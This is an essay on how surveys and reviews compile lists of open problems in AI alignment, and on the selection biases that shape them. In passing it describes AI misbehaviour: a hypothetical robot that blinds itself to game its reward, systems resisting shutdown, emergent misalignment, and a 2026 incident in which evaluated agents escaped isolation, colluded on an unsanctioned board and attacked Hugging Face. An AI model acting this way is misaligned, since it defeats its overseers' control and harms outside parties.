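# How surveys and mapping exercises collect the open problems of AI alignment, and how selection shapes the result

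## What it takes to turn many researchers' views into one list of open problems

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Developers usually train a system by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can score well on the stand-in without doing what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns its reward when the office is free of mess. Instead of cleaning, the robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no mess to report. Researchers have partial remedies for this kind of behaviour but no general one, so they devote much of their writing to setting out what remains unsolved.

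In this literature, an open problem is a question that somebody has written down as unsolved and worth researching. Students, funders and governments want lists of these questions for different reasons. Students need topics, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) was written mainly for readers who need one, with 200-odd questions that are each roughly the size of a dissertation. Funders want a ranking, and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow progress partly to uncertainty about which research directions reduce risk most per extra dollar. Governments tend to look for agreement, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI) argues that the world needs research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". One document can't easily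 provide a long list of manageable questions, a short ranking, and a list that no participant rejects, though readers often treat it as if it did.

### Five steps, and the bias that can enter at each

An aggregation exercise is an organised effort to turn many people's views, or many papers, into one list of problems or priorities. Whatever the format, the organisers fix the scope, draft a seed list (the first version, which others then comment on or rate), choose the people or papers, collect the views, and combine them. Each step can introduce a different form of selection bias, which is a systematic difference between the resulting list and the one that a fair sample of people or problems would have produced.

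The first step is to set the list's scope, which can exclude problems by definition. An organiser who asks only about chatbots will collect no problems about robots, and some readers will conclude that robots pose none. Real lists have more defensible boundaries, but they exclude just as much. Amodei and colleagues confined themselves to accidents, so their list omits privacy, fairness and deliberate misuse, even though they thought research on all of these urgent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves out research on AI policy altogether. Reasonable definitions of "alignment" also lead to different lists. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, wanted models that represent human values, including those that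 are hard to specify, so their alignment chapter includes the measurement of wellbeing and a proposal to build a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad.

A seed list anchors the result, because people who react to a draft mostly adjust it. If a draft has nine entries on testing models and one on training them, fifty commenters who each request a small change will probably leave it tilted towards testing. The postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* warned that it was "likely biased towards the research areas that I have the most experience with". O'Brien and colleagues drew their first categories largely from Anwar and colleagues, revised them with about 15 experts, and conceded that their own judgment about what to keep might have introduced bias.

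Then someone has to apply an inclusion rule, the stated or unstated test that decides which people or papers get in. This step can introduce ordinary sampling bias. If an organiser invites the thirty researchers she knows best, all from the same two departments, the panel may hold only two distinct opinions. Collections of papers can be biased in a similar way. According to its *Methodology*, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* searched, among other places, for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. Papers on the same questions that used other terms were less likely to be found. The review also acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that a person could already write a paper about.

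Collecting views introduces response bias, since the people who answer differ from those who don't. If a questionnaire on forty topics goes to two hundred researchers, the one whose own topic is short of money may be the most likely to reply. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 people and heard from 53. They sensibly encouraged respondents to rate only areas in which they had expertise, but this means many experts were probably rating their own line of work.

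The last step, averaging the scores, can produce an opinion that nobody holds. If half of a panel scores a topic five out of five and the other half scores it one, the report gives it a three. Documents that aim at consensus can also obscure disagreement. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) aims to synthesise "points of broad consensus", and a problem that a fifth of participants find decisive and the rest find confused has no obvious place in such a text.

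The biases can also reinforce one another. O'Brien and colleagues began their invitations with researchers who were first authors on papers cited as examples in their taxonomy, so the seed list influenced who voted. A missing entry can be repaired, because a participant may well ask for it, and their survey included a question for that purpose. A poor division of the subject is harder to fix, because participants' comments are already sorted under the old headings.

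### The counting problem

The length of a list is a poor measure of how much work remains, because lists divide the same field differently. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer, is an example. Amodei and colleagues left it out of their five problems and gave it one line among related topics, under the name of transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no heading either, and the closest match is the part of their monitoring chapter about hidden functions in a model. Anwar and colleagues made it one of 18 challenges and divided it into 11 parts. The *Shallow review* gives it 14 separate entries.

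Some of that increase is real, since far more people work on interpretability now than in 2016. But some of it comes from differences in what is counted as a problem. The same chapter of Anwar and colleagues' document contains one problem or eleven, depending on the unit. The whole document has 18 problems if each challenge counts as one, and more than 200 if each research question does. Similarly, the four problems listed by Hendrycks and colleagues become eleven if one counts the subsections.

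The *Shallow review* uses a different unit, the research agenda, which is a line of work that usually spans several papers and organisations. Its team grouped work into agendas based on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and split and merged agendas as it went. The resulting entries vary greatly in size. The team estimates that iterative alignment (adjusting a model by optimising its outputs) has more than 500 full-time staff, while a proposal for AI that models the world without acting in it has two outputs for the whole year.

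These differences matter mainly when people use the lists to allocate resources. If a funder split a budget equally among the entries, interpretability would get less than 6 per cent of the money under Anwar and colleagues' 18 challenges and close to a fifth under the seventy-odd agendas of the *Shallow review*, even though the funder's view of interpretability would be the same in both cases.

Sorting the agendas by problem gives a different result again. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems*, the same team matches its agendas to the difficulties they might address. It links 24 agendas to the problem of specifying human values but only 6 to corrigibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist correction or shutdown. Work on values may receive four times the effort, or the team may have divided it into smaller agendas, and the counts alone are not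 enough to tell which.

### Open, important and agreed

A reader who finds a topic on one of these lists may conclude that nobody has solved it, that solving it would matter a great deal, or that experts agree on one of those points. These claims need different evidence, and a list can support one without supporting the others.

Checking that a problem is open means looking for a solution and testing whether it holds up, which can be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and went unchallenged for years, so the problem seemed solved until someone found the flaw.

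Rating a problem's importance means forecasting what would happen if someone solved it. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents whether resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They asked separately whether spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable on that budget, including several in the security engineering that protects models from theft. If the survey had asked a single question about "priority", those areas might have ranked in the middle with no indication of why.

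We find out whether researchers agree by asking them, so a poor choice of whom to ask makes the answer unreliable.

A problem can be important, agreed on or open to research without being all three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material as a priority, but describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacle as getting developers to standardise and adopt what exists. Its contributors agree that the problem is important, but much of the remaining work is not open research. Amodei and colleagues remarked in 2016 that problems such as reward hacking, where a cleaning robot might blind itself to avoid seeing messes, had received very little study. A poll of machine-learning researchers a few years earlier would therefore probably have ranked reward hacking low, but that would have been weak evidence that it didn't matter.

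### From six authors to a hundred participants

The early lists were the work of a few people who knew each other. A 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI came with a set of research priorities and gathered thousands of signatures, but the list that later papers kept returning to was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that public discussion had dwelt too much on extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, and they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong:

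- The designer writes down the wrong objective. This covers negative side effects (the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker) and reward hacking.
- The designer knows the right objective but can't afford to check it often. The authors called this scalable oversight.
- The objective is fine and the learning goes wrong. The robot tries something disastrous while exploring, or meets conditions unlike those of its training, which is the problem of distributional shift.

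Being on this list means that a problem was open and that researchers could start experiments on it at once. The authors did not claim that these were the five most important problems in the field, though readers who know only the paper's title could easily think so.

Hendrycks and colleagues revised the list in 2021, "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". Their version had four problems: robustness against unusual events and attackers, monitoring, alignment, and what they called systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. The number fell from five to four while the scope grew, another example of the counting problem. They called the list non-exhaustive and did not rank the problems because, they argued, safety requires work on all four. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. Such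 overlap is understandable in a field that was small at the time, but it means the two lists are hardly independent where they agree.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a later outside criticism of the first list, takes three of the five problems, pairs each with a real case that fits its definition, and looks for parts of the case that the original categories fail to address. Few lists are checked against real events this way, and more often the next team reads the old list and updates it.

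Since then the number of contributors has risen steeply. Anwar and colleagues' paper had 42 authors, and the Singapore meetings of April 2025 and May 2026 each drew more than a hundred participants, from 11 and 13 countries respectively. A smaller group still does the drafting. A planning committee of eight prepared the 2025 consultation draft, so most of the new contributors joined at the comment stage, after the scope and seed list were set. This makes it harder to tell whose judgment the report reflects than it is with a small-team paper, and readers have to ask who chose the headings.

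Today's exercises come in four main kinds, and they differ most in who makes that choice.

| Kind of exercise | Example | Date | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-author survey | Anwar and colleagues | 2024 | The authors, by criteria they set themselves |
| Yearly review by a small team | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | 2025 | The team, which searches papers and posts and then asks researchers for corrections |
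| Convened consensus | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | 2026 | The writers, who revise the previous year's text after comments from a 14-person steering committee and the participants |
| Questionnaire | O'Brien and colleagues | 2025 | The survey's authors choose the items, and the respondents supply the scores |

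## Surveys written by dozens of authors

Of these four kinds of exercise, the multi-author survey is the easiest to mistake for a panel's verdict. The survey by Anwar and colleagues began as one doctoral student's project, and most of its 42 authors had smaller roles, but a reader could reasonably suppose that all 42 met and agreed on its 18 challenges.

### Who made the 2024 survey

David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, on 6 June 2024. He gave the main credit to Usman Anwar, then his second-year PhD student, who had "conceived and led the project" and done much of the research, writing and editing.

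The title page roughly shows what everyone else did. It marks 14 people as major contributors and 16 as advisers, including Krueger, and leaves 11 unmarked. Most of the names an outsider would recognise, such as Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, are in the advisory group. A reader who trusts the list because Bengio signed it therefore can't tell how much he advised on it.

The acknowledgements suggest that the paper began as an outline. Anwar and colleagues thank ten people, none of them co-authors, for comments on the idea and the "initial outline(s)", and note that Anwar is especially grateful. They then thank a longer list of people for feedback on the draft. The outline was a seed list, and Anwar was probably its main author, though some co-authors may have helped. A machine-learning journal published the paper in September 2024 after peer review. Reviewers can catch a misreported result,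 but would have difficulty noticing a problem missing from the list.

Krueger and Anwar wrote the forum post alone and warned that it "may not reflect the views of other authors". The warning was justified, because the post is much more opinionated than the survey. In it, they call the alignment community's optimism about interpretability unwarranted and say policymakers are far too optimistic about evaluations, the tests that developers and others run on models. They also say there is very limited evidence that terrorists could use language models to build weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders have no way to know how many of the other 40 authors agree.

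The leaders' opinions also seem to have influenced the survey. Krueger wrote that trade-offs between safety and performance had long been a core part of his worries about existential risk, and that they were mostly missing from the public conversation. These trade-offs are one of the survey's 18 challenges. He had also posted an argument in October 2022 against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations. The survey's chapter on interpretability has headings such as "Abstractions Used for Interpretability Are Often Dubious". An enthusiast might have covered much the same technical problems under more hopeful headings.

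### A rule that keeps "relatively undisputed" problems

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring the safety of language models would be very difficult without overcoming it. Among these challenges, they prioritized those that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)", ready for research, and relevant to harms from current and forthcoming models. In their limitations section, they describe the result as a focus on challenges that are imminent and "relatively undisputed". They refer readers to two other papers for the speculative ones. Krueger, one of the survey's leaders, co-wrote one of those papers and so took the omitted problems seriously, which means their absence from the list reflects the selection rule and is only weak evidence of what he believes.

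The survey has a second boundary, since it covers only large language models. The authors give this limited scope as their reason for leaving out several lines of work:

- agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions;
- systems whose safety someone can prove or formally verify;
- cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people;
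- the general theory of deep learning.

They don't claim that any of these is confused or unimportant. They acknowledge that 13 of the 18 challenges are fully technical, and that their treatment of the other five leans towards aspects that research could address. Governance is one of the 18 challenges but accounts for 34 of the 214 numbered questions. They also say that parts of the discussion, especially on governance, are biased towards the United States, Europe and China.

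The rule keeps some problems out and changes the form of those that get in. In alignment writing, for example, the term "mesa-optimisation" usually comes with the worry that training might produce a model that pursues a goal of its own, possibly different from the one its developers intended. Anwar and colleagues discuss the idea in their chapter on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their open questions there are which learning algorithms a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) can carry out internally, and whether results from toy problems such as linear regression hold for real language. A student could start experiments on these questions immediately, but the passage does not discuss the possibility that the learned goal is a bad one. Elsewhere, the survey similarly treats deception and power-seeking as tendencies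 that researchers should quantify and benchmark.

A survey that lists only undisputed problems can make a field look more united than it is. Suppose a field has 100 candidate problems. For 40 of them, 95 per cent of researchers accept that the problem is real, and for each of the other 60, only half do. Average acceptance across all 100 is 68 per cent. If an editor publishes only the 40, a poll of researchers about the published list will find 95 per cent acceptance, even though nobody has changed their mind. The poll would find the same figure if only one researcher in ten accepted each of the other 60 problems, so it doesn't measure how united the field is.

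Anwar and colleagues describe the field as divided. In the governance chapter, they complain of a "lack of academic consensus around AI risks and mitigations", which they think leaves academics unable to give policymakers clear guidance. They could list relatively undisputed challenges from such a field only by selecting for them. In the introduction, they state this selection rule in one sentence, without identifying who judged which problems were undisputed.

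People can all accept a problem and still dispute how it is described. One reader replied to the forum post that the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs" would mislead people who work on governance. The reader thought many of them would conclude that researchers already know how to make systems safe and only have to give up some performance. In the reader's view, the trade-off is with a lower bound on risk, which is much less comforting. This objection to the wording seems right to me, and checking whether the underlying problem is "undisputed" would not have revealed it.

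The rule is still reasonable for the survey's stated purpose. Krueger and Anwar pictured the typical reader as a first-year PhD student new to the subject. Such a student has a few years and needs something that examiners will recognise as a research question. If she spends those years on a speculative problem and the sceptics turn out to be right, she loses the most. The survey was also meant to rebut the idea that academics without a large computing budget can no longer do important work, which is another reason to favour questions that people can start on now. Another aim was to spread researchers out, since too many junior people were crowding into mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training).

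This is a convincing defence of a reading list for students, but it doesn't help a funder or an official who takes the same list as evidence of what experts agree on. Leaving out the disputed problems also harms students, though more slowly. If every guide for newcomers does so, few newcomers will work on those problems, and they may stay disputed as a result.

### Narrower surveys

A survey of a single technique or subfield is more likely to have authors who together know the whole subject. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) examines the main method developers then used to adapt chatbots to people's wishes. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that second model. The paper has 32 authors,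 two of whom share lead authorship.

Seven of the earlier paper's 32 authors also worked on the 2024 survey, which has 42, so the two papers have 67 distinct authors between them rather than 74. Anwar was listed nineteenth on the earlier paper and led the later one, while Stephen Casper jointly led the earlier paper and was a major contributor to the later one. This looks like recruitment through acquaintance, which is ordinary academic practice but very different from sampling.

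Casper and colleagues made bolder judgments than a rule about undisputed problems would allow. They labelled a problem "tractable" if better methods could deal with it inside the existing framework, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method that no longer counts as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, they treat simple mistakes by tired or hurried evaluators as tractable, but evaluators' inability to judge very difficult work, even with full information and plenty of time, as fundamental. They concede in a footnote that the distinction is "soft", and they explain their labels in an appendix.

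These labels are useful because people can dispute them. But each problem gets only one label, so the 32 authors appear to agree. If 20 of them thought the difficulty of judging hard work was fundamental and 12 thought AI assistants could fix it within the method, the label would be the same as if all 32 had agreed.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covers technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, for example by helping people assess whether a proposed measure would work. Its authors come from universities, policy institutes and companies, and they call it a taxonomy and "incomplete catalog" for researchers and funders. A catalogue can include a problem on one knowledgeable author's recommendation, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the other authors think it important. Because this catalogue is incomplete, a problem's absence is even weaker evidence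 that they think it unimportant.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest statement of whose opinions a survey contains. A note below the abstract explains that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the text on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, by synthesising the views of authors at universities, smaller research groups, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It adds that the perspectives "do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author". Taken literally, this means there may be nobody who believes the whole document. The admission is honest, but readers cannot find out who disagreed with what.

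Sharkey and colleagues report disputes in the wider literature, such as researchers' inconsistent use of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Anwar and colleagues also set out two rival theories of in-context learning and give both sides of the argument over whether developers should let anyone download their models. Disagreements between cited papers are easier to report than those between co-authors, and they make up most of the disagreements in these surveys.

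Surveys can list the same open problem even when their authors disagree about what follows from it. Anwar and colleagues list "Concept Mismatch between AI and Humans" among the difficulties of interpretability. In the forum post, Krueger went further and suggested that if AI systems don't share human concepts, they may not be interpretable even with the best imaginable tools. Sharkey and colleagues start from nearly the same premise, but conclude that reverse engineering is necessary because models work in such unfamiliar ways. Their example is a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. Counting the surveys that list the mismatch would miss that Krueger considers the mismatch a reason for pessimism about interpretability, while Sharkey and colleagues consider it a reason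 to pursue interpretability.

### What a co-author's name endorses

Stephen Casper co-wrote the surveys on human feedback, language models and mechanistic interpretability. If authorship means agreeing with every sentence, he has endorsed both a chapter that emphasizes how unreliable interpretability tools are and a review that describes what the field could achieve with better ones. Those positions are compatible, but they would lead a funder to rather different conclusions. Authorship may instead mean only that he contributed something useful, in which case he need not agree with everything in either text.

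The weaker reading fits the 2024 survey better. Its main text covers subjects from the computational limits of transformers to inequality and liability law in about 100 pages. Anwar and colleagues say the challenges are self-contained and can be read in any order, which would also have let specialists write them separately. The authors include an economist, Anton Korinek, and a law professor, Lilian Edwards, and it would be surprising if either had vetted the questions about learning algorithms inside transformers. The survey has 18 challenges, and 15 people, including Anwar, led the work or made a major contribution. Support for including any one challenge probably came from Anwar, Krueger and a few specialists, with no strong objection from the other authors.

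The lack of an objection is still some evidence that a chapter is reasonable. An adviser who thought it was nonsense would presumably have asked for changes or taken their name off the paper to protect their reputation. A long author list therefore makes absurd entries less likely. It does much less to prevent omissions, because hardly anyone withdraws from a paper for leaving out their favourite problem. And it is no guide to which of the 18 challenges matter most, since the authors didn't rank them.

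Being listed as an author can also imply support for more than a list of problems. Casper and colleagues propose auditing and disclosure standards for companies that use human feedback, and a researcher could easily accept their taxonomy but doubt the standards.

A survey with dozens of authors could, with little effort, make it much clearer whose views it reports. It could name who wrote each chapter. It could also have every author score each challenge's importance from one to five, and publish the spread of scores. For the 2024 survey, that would have meant 756 scores, taking each author perhaps ten minutes, and readers could have seen which challenges all 42 authors thought foundational and which had only a few keen supporters.

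### The 2024 list in hindsight

In the more than two years since the survey appeared, collusion between language-model agents (models that act with some independence) has become the most striking example of a listed problem that turned out to matter. Anwar and colleagues asked how developers could detect and prevent collusion and train agents to avoid it, and whether "watchdog" agents could help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

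The match isn't perfect. Some of the survey's questions about collusion use game-theoretic language, which suggests agents with separate interests conspiring at someone else's expense, whereas these agents were all part of the same company's evaluation. At least as good a match is a neighbouring question about whether groups of agents organise themselves and gain worrying capabilities that single agents lack. The authors deserve credit either way, but with 214 questions they were likely to anticipate some later problems, so the problems that faded and the ones they missed are just as informative.

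One of the survey's questions, whether training a model on reasoning traces (worked-out intermediate steps) robustly improves its reasoning, has lost importance. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in the same month as the survey's journal version. Other developers soon followed, with large gains in mathematics and programming. It is still reasonable to study how far such gains carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task, but the basic question no longer needs a place on a safety list, because developers had strong commercial reasons to answer it themselves. Anwar and colleagues had warned that work on performance might solve or sidestep some of their challenges.

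The best candidate for a problem the 2024 survey missed is emergent misalignment. In early 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, a chapter of the 2025 *Shallow review*, links to a set of open problems about the effect and describes it as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The 2024 survey has no heading for this effect. The nearest heading, "Finetuning Misgeneralizes in Unpredictable Ways", is broad enough to include it, but also broad enough to include almost any other surprise from fine-tuning. Whether the survey missed the problem depends on how specific a heading must be to count as a prediction.

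On the survey's website, Anwar and colleagues pose 18 questions about how capabilities change with scale, 6 about the risks of individual agents and 9 about groups of agents. The number of questions is a crude measure of attention, but these counts are roughly what one would expect from a rule that favours problems ready for research. In early 2024 scaling already had a substantial literature with well-defined puzzles, while work on language-model agents was much newer. Problems that become urgent often look speculative and badly defined a couple of years beforehand, so such a rule will tend to give them too little room.

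## Yearly reviews by small teams

A yearly review can include discoveries made after a survey was published, such as emergent misalignment, but it covers the work in less depth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says it is called shallow because its writers spent about two hours on each entry and are specialists in almost none of the work they describe.

### Earlier attempts

From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a yearly literature review and charity comparison, largely as a guide for donors. Larks weighed what each organisation had produced against its budget. This approach suits a non-profit that is asking for donations, but it is less informative about a team inside a large company or a professor funded by a university. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from 2022, listed the series among its predecessors.

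Also in 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues used software to group papers and forum posts by similarity for *Researching Alignment Research*. They converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then had the software group them. This produced five clusters, including one for governance and one for value alignment. People still had to choose the texts and name the clusters, but they didn't have to draft the headings in advance. The researchers also trained a classifier on their collection and found that it could identify relevant articles they had left out, though such a classifier will presumably work best on papers that resemble those already collected.

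The current series began in November 2023 with *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, in which Gavin complained that existing maps were mostly too old to guide anyone. He wasn't mainly trying to direct donations. He included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it, and he warned that he was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties. The forum account technicalities posts the series, and its archive lists two authors for that edition and five for the next.

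### How the team made the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition is a project of Arb Research, a small research consultancy, and covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team worked roughly in this order:

1. It collected links. Its software gathered papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, if the title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". It also took every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum, and every post filed under AI on LessWrong, a related discussion site. Four people's personal link collections, several conference pages and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter supplied more.
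2. It drafted headings, starting from the previous year's list, its own expertise and the first papers it had found.
3. It filtered the links. After the team had gathered about 300 by hand, it set up a language model to discard irrelevant ones and assign the rest to provisional agendas.
4. It went through the filtered links by hand and reclassified them, because the model had made systematic omissions.
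5. It divided some 70 agendas among its members, who wrote the entries.
6. It labelled the agendas with its best guesses about which core problems each might help to solve, how hard a version of alignment each was meant for, and what kind of work each involved.

The review's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives inconsistent figures for how many links the team found and kept. One page reports "2000+" links in the raw scrape, of which about 700 were included, but also mentions 3,300 candidate links and a final total of about 800. The team kept up to 35 per cent of the links by the first pair of figures and about 24 per cent by the second. The smaller numbers may be left over from an earlier stage of the project. Neither percentage is a true acceptance rate, because the team added many links by hand after the scrape.

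Its accounts of the search terms also differ, which matters more. The methods section gives the three phrases above, but the list of changes since 2024 describes a search for the single word "alignment". The team then had to remove papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated subject that uses the same word. The single-word search would find a paper about "LLM alignment", but a search for the three phrases could easily miss it.

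Finally, the team had ten friends in AI safety review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. The post thanks 34 people by name "and others", so perhaps a little over half of the 60 replied. Many of the 34 are researchers whose own work the review covers, including Neel Nanda, Owain Evans and Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote several of the surveys in the previous section. Specialists are best placed to notice a missing paper or a garbled summary, but they have little reason to point out that their agenda gets too much space or should be merged with a rival's.

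### What each step leaves out

The list of 120 researchers helps most with papers that the keyword search misses, but only for people whom the team already regards as AI safety researchers. Suppose two researchers write equally relevant papers about how a model's goals can change during training, and neither paper contains any of the three search phrases. If one of the researchers is on the list, the software collects her paper automatically. The other's paper gets in only if somebody happens to link to it or post about it.

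It is hard to say how much relevant work goes by other names. A commenter on the 2023 edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, claimed that most of the alignment work that will matter in the end is being done outside the label, for example in control theory. The commenter named fields but no papers, so this is more of a hunch than a finding. Gavin had admitted that he did not seek out academics who don't describe their work as alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) drew on a search of conferences and arXiv intended to find them, but conceded that academic work was still hard to discover.

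The language model introduces a different kind of omission, because it can reject relevant links. The team set the filter conservatively, which presumably means that it kept doubtful cases, and people checked every link that passed. But that check couldn't catch links the model had wrongly rejected. Having a person read a sample of a few hundred rejected links would have given a rough error rate.

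Relying on public sources distorts the picture most for work inside companies. The team estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, but its two entries on the subject list only 18 papers and posts. For red-teaming, where researchers deliberately attack a model to see how it misbehaves, the team estimates over 100 staff and lists 57 papers and posts. Red-teaming therefore has about three times as many listed publications as iterative alignment, with perhaps a fifth as many people. This is probably because most of the 500 people in iterative alignment work on commercial models and don't publish much of what they learn.

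The counts are also rough. The 57 links, for example, include two works listed twice and a funder's description of research it would like to fund. Two hours for an entry with 57 links allows at most about two minutes per link.

Early-stage research is the hardest to find with any of these steps. The 2024 team wrote that its choice of unit excluded "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". The 2025 team tried to include such work and admits that it mostly failed. No search term would fix this, because researchers who are still working out their question have no abstract to search.

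Funding could also influence the selection, though there is no sign that it did. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition and supports some of the agendas in it. Gavin disclosed in 2023 that he often worked with two of the groups in his network and had worked with a third.

### Twenty-four agendas on values and six on corrigibility

Readers are most likely to repeat the figures that come from the sixth step's labels. The core problems come from a list of 13 that David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, posted in August 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts 24 agendas for his first problem, specifying human values, and 6 for his second, corrigibility, as mentioned in the first section. The second problem is that corrigibility is "anti-natural", because a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to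 resist shutdown. It can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

The 24 agendas linked to the problem of specifying human values include sparse coding, which Arb Research describes as breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and data filtering, which removes harmful material from a model's training text. Researchers can work on either without trying to write down what people value. The team linked them to the problem because it guessed that their success would help. A funder who took all 24 agendas as attempts to specify values could easily conclude that corrigibility is neglected and values are not.

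An agenda can also count towards several problems. Sparse coding, for example, counts towards three, and the totals for the 13 problems add up to 128, although there are only about 70 agendas. So the figure of 24 means that the team thinks roughly a third of the agendas might help with specifying values. This is at best a crude measure of effort, because an agenda with two researchers counts as much as one with a hundred.

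The number of agendas on a problem is an even weaker guide to its importance or difficulty. There might be only six agendas on corrigibility because the problem is so hard that most people have given up on it, or so easy that ordinary training solves it. Researchers might also think it doesn't matter, or funders might not pay for it. The count would be six in each case, but a funder should respond differently to each.

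Dalrymple's wording also affects the result. "Corrigibility is anti-natural" is a claim as well as a topic, and researchers who expect ordinary training to produce obedient models have no reason to see their work as a response to it. This matters for iterative alignment, the largest agenda in the review. The 2024 team named none of the 13 problems as ones the agenda could help with, and wrote that it "implicitly questions this framing." The team estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment that year. A count by problem would omit all of them, although many were presumably training models to follow instructions, which is at least somewhat related to corrigibility.

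Some low counts come from the review's scope. The website shows no agendas for the sixth problem, which is that any plan able to end the danger from AI may be too complex for people to understand. The 2024 edition says that this problem falls largely outside the review's scope, as do three others, for which it warns of "large error bars". In 2025 those three problems have one, three and four agendas.

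Researchers don't always accept the labels a review gives their work. One told the 2024 team that his work on the foundations of agency shouldn't count towards the ninth problem, about bargaining between humans and a superintelligence, and that he hoped to clarify most of the problems rather than solve them. The team made his corrections. The 2025 review lists three agendas under the ninth problem, so reclassifying one of them would change the count by a third.

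The website describes the problems as "noncanonical" and attributes them to one particular view of the field. Dalrymple's post, *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, both set out the problems and argued for his own solution. The 2024 edition quotes an alternative list by Peli Grietzer and Tushant Jha, who divide alignment into six problems. One of the six, making sure that AI systems enhance human agency and don't erode it, has no obvious counterpart among Dalrymple's 13. If the team had used that list, some work that now looks marginal would have had its own column, and corrigibility would not have had one.

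### How much of the growth is real

The number of links in the review quadrupled in two years, from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team says this is because "we looked harder and the field has grown", and the search did change a great deal.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Search | Mostly agendas that Gavin already knew of | The 2023 list, the Alignment Forum, and some papers from arXiv and conferences | A systematic software search of many sources, plus links added by hand |
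| Test for inclusion | Gavin had heard of it, and somebody was recently working on it | "Vibes", meaning that it seemed relevant to the team | Relevance, as judged by a language model and then by a person |

The team also estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the 2024 team would have found about 360 links if it had repeated its search a year later. The 2025 team found 800. By this rough estimate, growth accounts for only about 60 of the 500 additional links, and the rest come from harder searching and new sections.

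The estimate depends on what the 20 per cent refers to. The number of papers may well have grown faster than the number of researchers, particularly now that language models help to write papers. If the number of papers grew by half, the same search would have found 450 links, and the remaining factor would be about 1.8. Even then, most of the increase would come from the method. The only way to settle this would be to run the 2025 software on the papers from 2023 and 2024, which is possible because the team has published its code.

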